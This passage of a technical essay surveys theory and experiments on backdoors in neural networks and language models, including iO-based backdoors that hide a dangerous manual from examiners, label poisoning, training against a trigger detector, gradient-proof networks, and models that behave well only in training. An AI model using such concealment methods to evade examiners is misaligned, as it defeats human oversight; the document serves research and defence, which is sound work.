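Suegami works at Machina iO, an Ethereum Foundation team trying to build working obfuscators. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter from the Zero Knowledge podcast, reports that obfuscating a circuit with four input bits can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. Four bits allow only 16 inputs, so if the circuit has one output bit, a complete table of its behaviour fits in two bytes. PSE, the Ethereum Foundation programme that includes the team, aimed in its roadmap to handle 64 or more input bits by the third quarter of 2026.

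In theory, obfuscated programs have become much smaller. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) traces one early line of constructions in which the obfuscated size grew roughly as s^10.92, where s is the size of the original program, and later as s⁵. For s = 1,000, that is a drop from about 10³³ to 10¹⁵, ignoring constant factors. The best general schemes now roughly double a program's size, and Jain, Jin and colleagues get below double for a large class of programs. These ratios apply to very large programs and leave out fixed overhead and running time, so they are consistent with a 50-gigabyte file for four bits of input.

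To produce one word, a language model with seven billion weights performs about seven billion multiplications. Each multiplication takes hundreds of gates, so the model would have trillions of gates as a Boolean circuit. Nobody can obfuscate anything close to that size today. The theorem below describes what a developer could do if iO became practical at that scale.

### A branch that never fires and one that does

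In 2024 Draguns and colleagues applied cryptographic ideas to backdoors in transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. In the same year, Kalavasis and colleagues proved that a developer with iO could hide a backdoor from examiners with white-box access, whatever method had trained the model. They assume that honest developers obfuscate their models before releasing them, in four steps. An honest developer

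1. trains a network by any method,
2. converts it into a Boolean circuit C that reads each input number to a fixed number of binary places,
3. applies an iO to the circuit,
4. converts the result back into a neural network.

The dishonest developer follows the same steps but alters the circuit between steps 2 and 3. By the theorem, if one-way functions and iO exist, the altered model is indistinguishable from the honest one even to examiners who have every weight, and the backdoor is non-replicable. The white-box results on random features cover only certain networks with a frozen random layer.

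The alteration adds a second circuit Ĉ, which holds the payload, and a lock that opens with a secret key. It must be impossible to tell whether any such key exists. Kalavasis and colleagues first consider using a hard logical formula as the lock, so that anyone who knows a solution can open the backdoor, while in an honest model the formula has no solution. This fails for two reasons. For any formula the developer picks, there is a short program that contains the solution and so detects the backdoor at once. And although no known efficient method solves every formula, nobody knows how to generate random formulas that are provably hard.

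They use a pseudorandom generator G instead, which stretches a random seed of, say, 128 bits to 256 bits. Let t be a string of 256 bits written into the circuit, and let

C_t(x, s, σ) = Ĉ(x) if G(s) = t and σ is a valid signature on x, and C(x) otherwise.

The proof goes from the honest model to the planted one in two steps. The first step replaces the obfuscated C with the obfuscated C_t, where t is 256 truly random bits. G has at most 2¹²⁸ outputs among 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so with probability at least 1 − 2⁻¹²⁸ no seed produces t. The condition then never holds, so C_t gives the same output as C on every input, and iO guarantees that an efficient examiner can't tell the two obfuscated circuits apart.

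Second, the developer replaces the random t with G(s*), where s* is a random seed that the developer keeps. Someone who has s* and can sign can now satisfy the condition. If an efficient examiner could detect this change, anyone could test whether a 256-bit string came from G by putting it into the circuit as t, obfuscating the circuit and running the examiner's test. That would break the generator.

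The examiner's total advantage is at most the sum of the advantage against the iO, the advantage against the generator, and 2⁻¹²⁸. Obfuscation hides a branch that can never run, and the generator makes it hard for the examiner to detect that this branch can run.

The signature is needed because the seed is the same every time, so anyone who saw one working input could otherwise copy the seed into others. Kalavasis and colleagues leave the signature out of their version for language models, so anyone who read one leaked prompt could use the backdoor permanently.

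### Why the honest models must be obfuscated too

Every step of the proof compares one obfuscated circuit with another. An examiner could immediately tell the planted model from an ordinary trained network, because iO makes equivalent circuits look alike only when both have been obfuscated.

The conversion back into a network makes the difference especially obvious. Input numbers close to a rounding boundary can confuse the circuit, so for an input of n numbers, the network of Kalavasis and colleagues runs the circuit on 2n + 1 slightly shifted copies of the input and takes the median of the results. For a small image of 784 pixels, that means 1,569 copies of an obfuscated circuit side by side, and ordinary training would never produce that. (The language-model version doesn't need this step, since text already comes in discrete units.)

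Bogdanov and colleagues object that even the honest models in this theorem must contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them less natural than models with a random first layer. Kalavasis and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that companies have reasons to obfuscate the models they release, since doing so can protect trade secrets and make it harder to recover personal data from the weights. They compare this to Microsoft Office, which Microsoft distributes as machine code without the source.

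The paper also suggests that a company could hand over an obfuscated model without revealing more than queries would, but iO doesn't guarantee that. It guarantees that the obfuscated model reveals no more than any equivalent program of the same size would. For some programs, every such equivalent reveals everything, so an honest developer gets less protection from the pipeline than the paper suggests.

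### From a flipped label to a manual

In the loan example, Ĉ only has to output "approve". But the proof doesn't depend on what Ĉ does, because the branch containing it can't run in the proof's first step, so Ĉ can be any circuit of manageable size. In Kalavasis and colleagues' theorem on language models, Ĉ is a second language model, and the time needed to plant it grows polynomially with the size of both models.

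They prove that examiners can't detect the planted model. The further claim that examiners can't extract its contents is an inference from the earlier point that hiding a secret's presence also hides its content. If an efficient extractor without the seed wrote out the manual noticeably more often from the planted model than from the honest obfuscated one, a tester with a copy of the manual could use the extractor to tell the two models apart. The same argument applies to a single chapter, or any part that a program can recognise.

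So no efficient extractor with white-box access but without the seed can recover the manual from the planted model any better than from an honest model that never contained it. The developer can still get the manual with one prompt.

An extractor may edit the weights, switch off parts of the network or train it further, as long as the procedure is efficient. With the plain signature backdoor, an examiner could force the signature check to accept and then read the answer. If the same attack worked here, it would extract the manual from planted models but not from honest ones, so the two would be distinguishable.

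### What equal size requires

The definition of iO covers only circuits of equal size, and C_t is larger than C because it adds the payload, the generator and the signature check. Kalavasis and colleagues include the size condition in their definition, but they apply the definition to C and C_t in their proof without mentioning padding. The fix is to pad C with idle gates before obfuscating it. Jain, Jin and colleagues point out that cryptographers do this routinely, and show that in many cases a public random string can replace the idle gates.

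For hidden knowledge, the repair matters because it changes what honest developers have to do. They must pad their models by at least the size of the payload, and how much that is depends on what the dishonest developer wants to hide. The following estimates are inferences:

| Payload | Extra circuit | Padding needed in honest models |
|---|---|---|
| A flipped label | The generator and the signature check | Tiny |
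| A 50,000-word manual | A few million more gates | A few parts in a million of a model with trillions of gates |
| A second model of the same size | As many gates as the original | As many gates as the original, which doubles the total size |

Hiding a fixed text adds little to a model's size, because a circuit can store the text almost as compactly as a file can. Hiding a skill, such as troubleshooting someone's laboratory work over a long conversation, may need something closer to a second model. If honest developers didn't pad their models that much, an examiner could work out how large an obfuscated model of the declared design should be and notice that the one under examination was twice that size.

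Even under a strict limit on padding, a dishonest developer could hide a payload by finding a smaller circuit that computes exactly the same function as C. The payload would fill the gates saved, bringing the total to the size the examiner expects. The proof would still hold, because iO's guarantee depends only on the function and the total size. Training doesn't minimize circuit size, so C probably has some unnecessary gates. But finding a smaller circuit that matches C exactly is hard in general, so it isn't clear how much a developer could hide this way in practice.

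Surplus capacity is therefore a useful warning sign only when the hidden payload is large. Weights without visible structure are not a warning sign in an obfuscated model, because obfuscated models with no hidden payload have them too.

### Banning obfuscated submissions

The theorem no longer applies if a regulator refuses to examine obfuscated models. A bad-faith developer then has to submit a model that looks like the product of ordinary training, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a model with planted knowledge would look that way. The developer loses the proof that no method can find the hidden knowledge, but the ban doesn't give the examiner a method for finding it in ordinary weights.

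The rule would barely affect honest developers at present, because none of them can run an iO on a language model. If iO became practical, some would want to use it for the reasons that Kalavasis and colleagues give. They could publish only the obfuscated model and give the regulator the original, together with the random numbers that the obfuscator used. The regulator could then run the obfuscator on the original and check that the result matches the published file exactly. Goldwasser and Rothblum's argument implies that anyone who can efficiently extract something from the published version could also extract it from the original, padded to the size the obfuscator received. A finding that no efficient extractor gets the knowledge out of the original would therefore also hold for the published version.

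The rule can't define "obfuscated" as unreadable, because every large neural network is hard to read, and a developer could dispute any judgement based on how the weights look. A clearer rule would require the submitted weights to be the direct output of a declared training method on a declared network design. A network assembled from converted circuits would fail that test, however its developer described it.

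The rule also has to cover parts of a model. Jain, Jin and colleagues study programs with a large public part and a small secret part, and describe an obfuscator that scrambles only the secret part. The size of the scrambled code grows with the secret part, not the public one. This suggests that a developer could leave billions of weights public and scramble only a small module containing the lock and the manual. If honest developers were allowed to ship a scrambled module of the same size, perhaps to protect a licence check, the proof would apply again.

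The ban does not rule out the random-feature backdoors, because a model that contains one can be the direct output of the declared training method. However, those backdoors do not hide a body of knowledge, such as a manual.

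## Does it matter how the hidden behaviour was put there?

A developer who has to submit the direct output of a declared training method can't write a lock into the weights by hand, but can still include training examples that teach the model a hidden behaviour. Researchers call this poisoning. Greenblatt and colleagues made their password-locked models in much this way. Kaneko proved that poisoning labels alone can't provide the cryptographic protection that the backdoors described so far have.

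### When only the labels carry the secret

A backdoored model has a rule that determines which inputs trigger the hidden behaviour. If the trigger is one odd word, an examiner who finds the word can block it. If any text in a certain style is a trigger, the developer can write a new one each time the examiner blocks one, so the examiner needs to recover the rule itself.

Kaneko's theorem covers developers who use V in training only to label inputs. The developer draws inputs from a distribution D and labels each one as a trigger or not. The developer then uses an efficient training method, Train, to make the model respond badly to triggers and normally to everything else. The developer may choose D and run the training, but the network's design, its starting weights and the random numbers used in training cannot depend on V.

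Call the labelled sample S. Suppose the finished model misses a share ε₁ of triggers and wrongly gives the bad response to a share ε₀ of other inputs. Define

h_S(x) = 1 if the backdoor in Train(S) fires on x, and 0 otherwise.

Kaneko's first lemma is that h_S is a learned copy of the secret rule, with

Pr[h_S(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁).

Train depends on V only through the labels in S, so anyone with such a sample can run it. Checking whether the backdoor fires on x then gives a prediction of V(x), which is wrong only when the backdoor misses a trigger or fires on an input that isn't one. If half the inputs are triggers, and the model misses 10 percent of them and wrongly fires on 4 percent of the rest, the prediction is wrong 7 percent of the time. Train therefore turns labelled examples into a rule for predicting new labels, which makes it a learning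 algorithm for V.

Under standard assumptions, cryptographers know rules that no efficient algorithm can learn from labelled examples, such as rules computed by a keyed pseudorandom function. Poisoned labels can't install a rule like that, because a training method that succeeded would be an efficient learner for it. Any rule that they can install is learnable. An examiner with as many labelled examples as the developer used, from the same distribution, can recover it by running the developer's own training method. (Kaneko assumes that everything about the method except V is public.)

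Giving the rule a secret key doesn't change this. If the key has to appear in the prompt, an examiner who sees all the model's inputs can read it. If the key affects the weights only through the labels, the lemma applies as before. The result also covers the poisoning of preference data, the comparisons between replies that developers use to train chatbots.

### The same test on four language models

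Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1023. The rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added up the products, and kept the remainder after division by 1024. The input was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

In the easy version, one secret position had weight 1 and the others had weight 0, so the rule only checked whether one number was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. Recovering them from labels is a variant of Learning With Errors, the problem behind many of the lattice results. In both versions, only the attacker knew the weights.

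The attacker trained a model to answer triggers with a fixed phrase. The defender trained the same starting model to say whether an input was a trigger, using the same number of labelled examples. In the table, accuracy is the average of the success rates on triggers and on other inputs, so guessing gives 50 percent. The ranges are across the four models.

| Trigger examples | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
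|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–52% | 48–54% | 49–51% | 49–51% |
| 100 | 53–62% | 51–59% | 48–51% | 49–51% |
| 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% | 49–52% | 50–52% |
| 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule and 10,000 triggers, the models reached 82 to 87 percent accuracy on their training examples, but they had memorised the labels without learning the rule. On new inputs, Llama-3-8B gave the bad response to 30 percent of triggers and 30 percent of other inputs.

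Three published attacks, triggered by a sentence structure, a writing style and a pattern of word choices, gave similar results. The attacker's accuracy was 86, 79 and 90 percent respectively, and the defender's was 84, 80 and 88 percent. The attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but that didn't make their rules hard to learn.

Sixteen weights are few by cryptographic standards. Kaneko says that at this size gradient-based training, the usual way of adjusting a network's weights in small steps, fails to install the hard rule, but doesn't claim that every efficient method would fail. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training fails to install the rule, while the claim that no efficient poisoning method could install a rule that is truly hard to learn depends on the proof.

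### Where the trigger examples would come from

The theorem assumes the examiner has a sample that contains triggers. The examiner can easily label the inputs by running the model on each one and checking for the bad response. But finding triggers may be very difficult, and Kaneko says a developer can ensure this by choosing rare ones.

Another of Kaneko's experiments measured this difficulty. An input was a trigger if it contained all of k secret strings, with k between 1 and 10. With correct labels, the defender needed either as many examples as the attacker to reach 95 percent accuracy or one step more on a scale from 30 to 10,000. When the defender instead had to find likely triggers with Piccolo, an existing method that searches a model for them, the number of examples it needed didn't change for one or two strings and rose by about one step for three to eight. With ten strings, most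 runs didn't reach 95 percent even with 10,000 examples.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned data, so methods for extracting memorised text can recover some of it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one part of that approach, generating text without a prompt, on a model whose trigger was an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have activated it.

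The trigger may also be recoverable from the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a statistic that uses only the weights to rank every word or word piece in a model's vocabulary by how likely it is to belong to a trigger. The top candidate was part of the trigger in 12 of 14 models whose attacker had left the early layers untouched, and in 10 of 12 whose attacker had retrained those layers on clean data to cover the traces. When the attacker added the statistic to the training objective as a penalty, the statistic recovered the trigger in none of the models, and the backdoor worked as well as before. Few models were tested, but the last result suggests that a detector is much less useful if the developer can train against it.

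The need for trigger examples is a serious limitation when looking for hidden knowledge. In Kaneko's setting, a defender has seen some triggers and wants to recognise the rest. A regulator checking whether a model contains a dangerous manual would need only one trigger, because the model would respond to it with the manual. Reconstructing the trigger rule would help the regulator filter later prompts, but the regulator would already know that the model contains the manual.

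Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing a rule and doesn't show that an examiner can detect that one exists. For example, "the prompt contains this 128-bit password" is a very easy rule to learn, since every trigger contains the same string. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a developer installing it through labels. But an examiner who has never seen a trigger would have no examples to learn it from.

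### A game with a random trigger

Kaneko's result puts limits on how the developer plants the behaviour. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, let the attacker change the model in any way at all, and limit the choice of trigger instead. The paper defines a game over a class F of yes-or-no functions, which could be all the networks of a certain design:

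1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give the wrong answer on x* but may disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

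The defender gets the full description of the function and can draw more inputs from D. The defender's confidence is the probability that it wins. It can win half the time by guessing.

The defender has an easier task than an examiner who has only the model, because the defender also receives the input it must judge. Christiano and colleagues chose this version of the task because Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that detecting a backdoor without such an input can be infeasible.

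The attacker must choose the original function before seeing x*, and this order matters. Suppose each function in F answers "yes" on exactly one input and "no" on all others. If the attacker could see x* first, it could let f be the function that answers "yes" on x* and f* be one that answers "yes" on some other random input, in effect removing a backdoor from f and calling the result backdoored. These functions disagree on only two inputs. Whichever one the defender receives, it sees a function with one random "yes" input, together with an unrelated random input, so even with unlimited computing power it can only guess which one it has.

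If the attacker could choose the trigger freely, the same symmetry would arise, because for any two functions that differ on one input, either could be the original and the other the backdoored version. Drawing the trigger at random after the attacker has committed to f breaks the symmetry.

### Why flexible models are harder to defend

Without limits on computing power, the defender's best confidence depends on how flexible the class F is, which is usually measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

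Loan rules that approve everyone whose income is at or above a cut-off have VC dimension 1. Some cut-offs approve a given applicant and others refuse them, but no cut-off approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer. Rules that approve incomes between a lower and an upper limit have VC dimension 2. They can produce every combination of approval and refusal for any two applicants with different incomes, but they can't refuse the middle one of three applicants while approving the other two.

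Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a class of VC dimension d, the best confidence the defender can reach is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Their proof puts the best confidence between 1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, and never below one half. With d = 1,000 and a backdoor that changes at most one input in a million, it lies between 98.5 and 99.95 percent. If the backdoor may change one input in a thousand, the upper limit drops to 50.05 percent, and the defender might as well toss a coin.

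The defender wins by relearning the function from examples. In the one-in-a-million case, the defender draws 200,000 inputs and labels them with the function it received. Even if that function has a backdoor, the chance that the sample contains a changed label is at most 20 percent. If it contains none, the defender can use the sample to predict the original function's output on the suspicious input, with an error rate of at most d/200,001, or about half a percent. The defender repeats this with many fresh samples. If most predictions differ from the model's answer, the input is probably a trigger.

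A rarer backdoor is easier to catch this way, though it is harder to find with random prompts. The defender already has the suspicious input, so does not have to find it by chance, and a rare backdoor hardly affects the examples the defender learns from.

The strategy fails when the class is flexible enough to shatter the likely inputs, meaning that it contains a function for every possible labelling of them. The defender then can't infer the right label for x* from the labels of the other inputs, so the attacker can flip it without making the function look any more unusual.

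### What an efficient defender can do

The relearning strategy that reaches this bound takes exponential time in general. But if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in F from labelled examples, it can replace the slow step. Christiano and colleagues use this to prove that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, as long as the backdoor changes a small enough share of inputs.

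For Boolean circuits in general, the answer is the reverse. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against every circuit of polynomial size. The proof uses a pseudorandom function whose key can be "punctured" at one input, so that it still computes the function everywhere else. The correct output at the punctured input looks like a random bit to anyone without the full key.

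The original f is an obfuscated program that uses a secret key to compute one pseudorandom bit for each input. The backdoored f* is an obfuscated program that contains the key punctured at the trigger x*, with the wrong bit for x* written in. An intermediate program contains the same punctured key but the correct bit. It computes the same function as f, so indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) makes the two hard to tell apart. It differs from f* only in that one bit, and without the full key no efficient algorithm can tell whether the bit is right. So an efficient defender can't tell f from f*, even when given x*.

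This barrier comes only from the defender's limited computing power. Suppose that inputs have 128 bits and every circuit in the class can be described in a billion bits. The class then has at most 2 to the power of a billion circuits, so its VC dimension is at most a billion. The backdoor changes the output on one input in 2¹²⁸, so by the theorem a defender with unlimited time would lose with probability at most about 4 in 10²⁹.

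Like the impossibility of perfect obfuscation, the theorem only rules out a method that works for every circuit, and its proof uses an unusual circuit whose correct answers look random. It also concerns a flipped bit, which the defender can't recognise as wrong. The theorem is therefore a problem for someone who checks loan decisions one at a time, but it doesn't stop a defender who has the trigger for a hidden manual from running the model and reading the output.

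Some classes are easy to defend for a different reason. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input and outputs the answer stored at the leaf where the path ends. If the tree has 1,000 leaves, most random inputs reach a leaf after a modest number of tests. A leaf that comes after k different tests is reached by a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of random inputs, so a backdoor that affects very few inputs must be at the end of a long path.

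The defender only has to count the different questions on the input's path through the tree. For a tree with 1,000 leaves, a confidence of 99 percent and a backdoor that changes fewer than one input in 10¹⁰, the defender rejects any input whose path contains 17 or more different questions. This takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no further examples. The proof assumes that D is uniform (all inputs are equally likely).

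Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it uses how the function arrives at its answer. They hope to find similar defences for richer models, but an example by Thomas Read shows an obstacle. A natural defence for Boolean formulas is to look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. We can backdoor the formula "xₙ AND xₙ₋₁" by adding a part that checks whether the first n − 1 bits are all 1. Written plainly, that part outputs 1 on only one random input in 2ⁿ⁻¹, so it stands out when the trigger arrives. Read rewrote the formula so that it computes the same function but every gate receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight. A defender who checked each gate would notice nothing unusual without first simplifying the formula.

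Nobody knows how far efficient defence extends between these cases. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether it is possible for circuits whose number of layers grows like the logarithm of the input length. Such circuits cannot be learned efficiently, assuming a standard problem is hard.

They study backdoors because they worry about AI systems that learn, without anyone planting the behaviour, to behave well when they can tell they are in training and badly otherwise. In that case, no attacker has to commit to a function before the trigger is chosen at random, so the guarantee for relearning doesn't carry over. They do suggest that access to the whole training process could help. In their circuit construction, anyone with the full key can find the trigger easily.

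### What a bad-faith developer has to control

Kaneko sorts earlier backdoors by how information about the secret rule enters the model. Every cryptographic backdoor in that comparison uses something other than labels, such as the random numbers in training or the weights. The developer could also craft the training inputs around a key, or have the model consult an outside service that checks the rule. An examiner can cut off such a service by running the model offline.

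The main constructions need the following:

| Construction | What the developer controls | What else has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | The finished model | The examiner can only ask questions |
| Secret direction in random weights (Goldwasser and colleagues) | The random numbers used in training | Honest models also have an untrained random layer |
| Balanced first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | The random numbers for the first layer | Honest models also have a frozen random first layer, and later layers roughly preserve distances |
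| Second circuit behind a lock (Kalavasis and colleagues) | The finished model | iO exists, and honest developers obfuscate and pad their models |
| Wrong bit at a random input (Christiano and colleagues) | The finished model | iO exists, and the original function is obfuscated too |

In every row the developer also has to keep a secret from the examiner, usually a key, and in all but the first row the developer depends on what honest developers do.

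An examiner can take away some of these powers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that whoever checks the training could supply the random numbers, or that several servers could generate them jointly, in which case only one server needs to be honest. Together with a proof that the agreed program ran on the agreed data, this would remove the openings that the two random-layer constructions use. They add that this approach suits a company that only rents out computing power. It is much harder to apply when the company also decides how to train the model, as the developer of a large language model does.

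A developer would need everything in the fourth row of the table, including an iO scheme that can handle a language model, to hide a whole manual from an examiner who reads every weight and to prove that no efficient method can find it.

A developer who only poisons labels can still train a model to output a manual when given a password. But the developer has no proof that the password or the manual is hidden from someone who reads the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect that poisoning would usually leave statistical traces in the weights.

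## Can hidden knowledge be removed without first being found?

An examiner who can't find a backdoor may still be able to break it. The usual method is to train the model a little more on other data, hoping this will disrupt the backdoor. This is also a common test for hidden abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues restored much of their password-locked models' performance with very little further training.

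Both uses depend on gradient descent, the standard training procedure. A number called the loss measures how bad the model's outputs are. The procedure computes the gradient, which lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight alone changed slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If every rate in the gradient is zero, no weight moves.

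### A network that training leaves unchanged

In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, from any network N, a developer can quickly build a network N′ that gives the same output on every input but has a gradient of zero for any loss. N′ is larger by a constant factor and one layer deeper. It consists of three identical copies of N side by side, each of which outputs 0 or 1, and a final unit that takes a majority vote by returning 1 if the outputs add up to at least 3/2.

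Changing one weight in a copy can change only that copy's output, and the other two outvote it. A small change to a weight in the final unit has no effect either, because the total is always 0 or 3 and the cutoff of 3/2 could be anywhere between those numbers without affecting the result. Since a small change to any single weight leaves the output the same, every rate of change is zero and gradient descent doesn't update the weights.

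The proof considers changes to one weight at a time. Changing the matching weight in all three copies does change the output, so adding random noise to all the weights could still disrupt the network. An examiner could also delete two copies and train the third, which is N itself. Exact duplicates are easy to spot in the weights. The developer could disguise them, for instance by reordering the units in each copy, but it is harder to hide that the network stays exactly the same after a round of training, which an ordinary network doesn't. The theorem therefore mainly concerns customers who adjust a model without looking inside it.

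The signature backdoor survives further training even if the network contains only one copy of it. No training example carries a valid signature, so the signature check rejects them all. If the check ends in a threshold gate or a ReLU unit, its output is zero and stays zero when a weight inside it changes slightly, so training leaves those weights unchanged. The rest of the network trains normally, so nothing looks odd overall.

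Training on dangerous questions also leaves a manual stored behind the check unchanged, because it teaches the examples' contents only to the ordinary part of the network. A model that is slow to relearn a subject may therefore still hold a complete text on it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe checks based on lattice problems that look more like ordinary network layers, but they couldn't prove that someone reading the weights would fail to notice them.

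### Averaging over nearby inputs

Another defence leaves the weights alone and changes how people use the model. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse smoothing, which replaces the output h(x) with the average of h over many noisy copies of x. The noise added to each of the input's d numbers comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In the loan example, the altered application x′ is close to the original x, so their noisy copies largely overlap and the averages are similar. If h outputs numbers between −1 and 1, the smoothed model h̃ satisfies

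|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − x′‖,

where e√2 is about 3.84. This holds for every h, however maliciously designed. About 1,060 runs of the model give an estimate of the average that is within 0.1 of the true value 99 percent of the time, whatever the size of the model.

Smoothing reduces accuracy. If the correct answer changes by at most L per unit of distance and inputs are spread evenly over some region, smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√d to the average error. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with values from 0 to 255, and we want to stop a backdoor from moving the output by more than 0.25. If the backdoor changes one pixel by one step, the bound requires noise of about 15 steps per pixel, which leaves the picture recognisable. If it changes 100 pixels by ten steps each, the required noise is about 1,540 steps per pixel, six times the full range of brightness, which destroys the picture.

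A developer who knows σ can therefore choose a larger change. Noise defeats the plain signature backdoor, because one wrong bit makes a signature invalid. But the developer can store the signature with an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy to recover the signature from a noisy copy.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that smoothing also fails if the developer corrupts the model's answers on every input near a chosen one. The average over those inputs is then wrong, but they can be such a small share of all inputs that the model's measured accuracy hardly changes. The paper proposes querying the model on inputs that are not near the one in question.

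### Correcting a program without locating its errors

They compare the idea to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The technique comes from the 1980s and relies on random self-reducibility, which means that anyone who can solve randomly chosen instances of a problem can use that ability to solve any particular instance.

Their example is a program P that adds and subtracts modulo n, meaning that it keeps only the remainder after division by n. P is wrong on 15 percent of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, pick a random number u and compute

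C(x, +, y) = P( P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u) ).

With n = 100, x = 37, y = 45 and u = 80, the inner calls should give 17 and 65. Adding these gives 82, the right answer, because u cancels out. All three calls are correct with probability 0.85³, or about 0.61, so a single run is less reliable than calling P directly. But the right answer still comes up more than half the time, so it can be found by repeating the run with a new u each time and taking the majority answer. This works without finding out which of P's answers were wrong. For a large n, the majority answer of 101 runs is wrong about 1 percent of the time, and that of 501 runs less than one time in a million.

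A dishonest developer would choose where the errors fall. Suppose P is wrong whenever its first number is 37, which is one input in a hundred. Then P(37, +, u) is wrong for every u, so the correction fails for exactly the sums the developer targeted. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore design their methods so that each question, taken by itself, follows the ordinary distribution of inputs. A model that is accurate on that distribution is then probably right on each question, whichever input the developer targeted.

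### When a model counts as clean

A task usually has many models that are accurate enough, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define a backdoor as any procedure that maliciously picks one of them. Their test of security, called canonicalisation, removes the effect of that choice. For each task, the defender names a distribution of clean models, such as the models that honest training would produce. A mitigator is an efficient procedure that can question the suspect model and draw fresh labelled examples. In the strongest version, it is secure if, for every suspect model f with error at most ε₀,

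TV(M(f), G) ≤ μ(s).

Here M(f) is the distribution of models that the mitigator outputs, G is the distribution of clean models, TV is total variation distance, and μ(s) is negligible in a security parameter s that the defender sets. The output must also be accurate. Whichever accurate model the developer submits, the defender gets a model drawn from practically the same distribution.

The defender can check the suspect model's accuracy on random examples but has to assume that the task belongs to a suitable family and that the developer didn't choose it. In the game of Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, the attacker chooses the function.

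A global mitigator produces a new model, while a local mitigator keeps the suspect model in use and answers one input at a time. Either is worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources than training a new model from scratch.

### The tasks with a proof

The global method works for some functions of n inputs, each of which is +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of a subset of the inputs. The theorem requires the inputs to be uniformly distributed and the correct answers to be close to a function h whose non-zero weights are all at least τ in absolute value.

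If τ = 0.3, the theorem allows a mean squared error of up to 0.0025 for both the suspect model and h. Each weight of the suspect model is then within 0.1 of the corresponding weight of h, so it is at least 0.2 in size where h has a non-zero weight and at most 0.1 where h has none. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds large weights by querying the model, can separate the two groups and return the exact list of parities that h uses. The mitigator then estimates the weights from fresh examples, without using the suspect model. Every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list, so the developer's choice of model does not affect the result.

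The method covers functions that depend on only a few of their inputs, and shallow decision trees. For a tree of depth ten on 1,024 inputs, it takes less computation than any known way of learning such trees from random examples. But it requires the suspect model to be wrong on at most about one input in 38 million.

The local methods cover tasks where the correct answer is close to a linear function or a polynomial, on inputs distributed uniformly over a convex region. To answer an input x* when the function is linear, the mitigator picks two random points on a straight line through x*, queries the model at both, and extrapolates to x*. It repeats this and takes the median of the results. It has to choose the points carefully, because each must be uniformly distributed over the region, and in many dimensions almost all of a region's volume lies near its edge. The number of queries doesn't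 depend on the number of dimensions n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples.

The two points are usually close together and far from x*, so small errors in the model's answers become large errors when the line is extended to x*. With 1,000 dimensions, the model has to be accurate to within 1/20,000 on most inputs for the mitigated answer to be within 1. If the noise in the true labels isn't malicious, a refined method reduces the factor by which errors grow from about n to about n^0.9, where n is the number of dimensions, and stops the developer from pushing the average answer up or down. For polynomials of degree k, the mitigator uses k + 1 points on a line, and errors can grow by a factor of about (nk²)^k.

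### Why no method works for every task

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explain why a mitigator needs to know something about the task. If the suspect model happens to be perfect, mitigation amounts to learning the task from a source that answers any question correctly. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 that such a source gives almost no advantage to a learner that must work for every distribution of inputs. The learner can instead draw a large random sample of inputs with their correct answers, treat it as the full set of inputs, and look up the answers to its own questions there. A mitigator that worked for every distribution would therefore be no more efficient than training from scratch.

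Tasks whose correct answers follow no pattern show the same thing more directly. Knowing the answer to one question doesn't help predict the answer to another, so a mitigator can only store the answers it has seen. A learner does equally well with about twice as many random examples as the mitigator's examples and questions combined. These arguments concern defenders who can only ask questions. The paper leaves open whether reading the weights would help, and whether a suitable structure exists in commonly used kinds of data.

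### From correct answers to missing ones

These theorems restore correct answers, but removing knowledge requires making some correct answers unavailable. If somebody deletes the answer to 37 + 45 from the addition program, the corrector C still returns 82 because it works out the answer from other sums. For knowledge with this structure, random self-reducibility gives an extractor, so deleting a single answer doesn't make it unavailable. A manual is less regular than addition, but a dangerous fact that follows from harmless ones can be recovered from them in a similar way.

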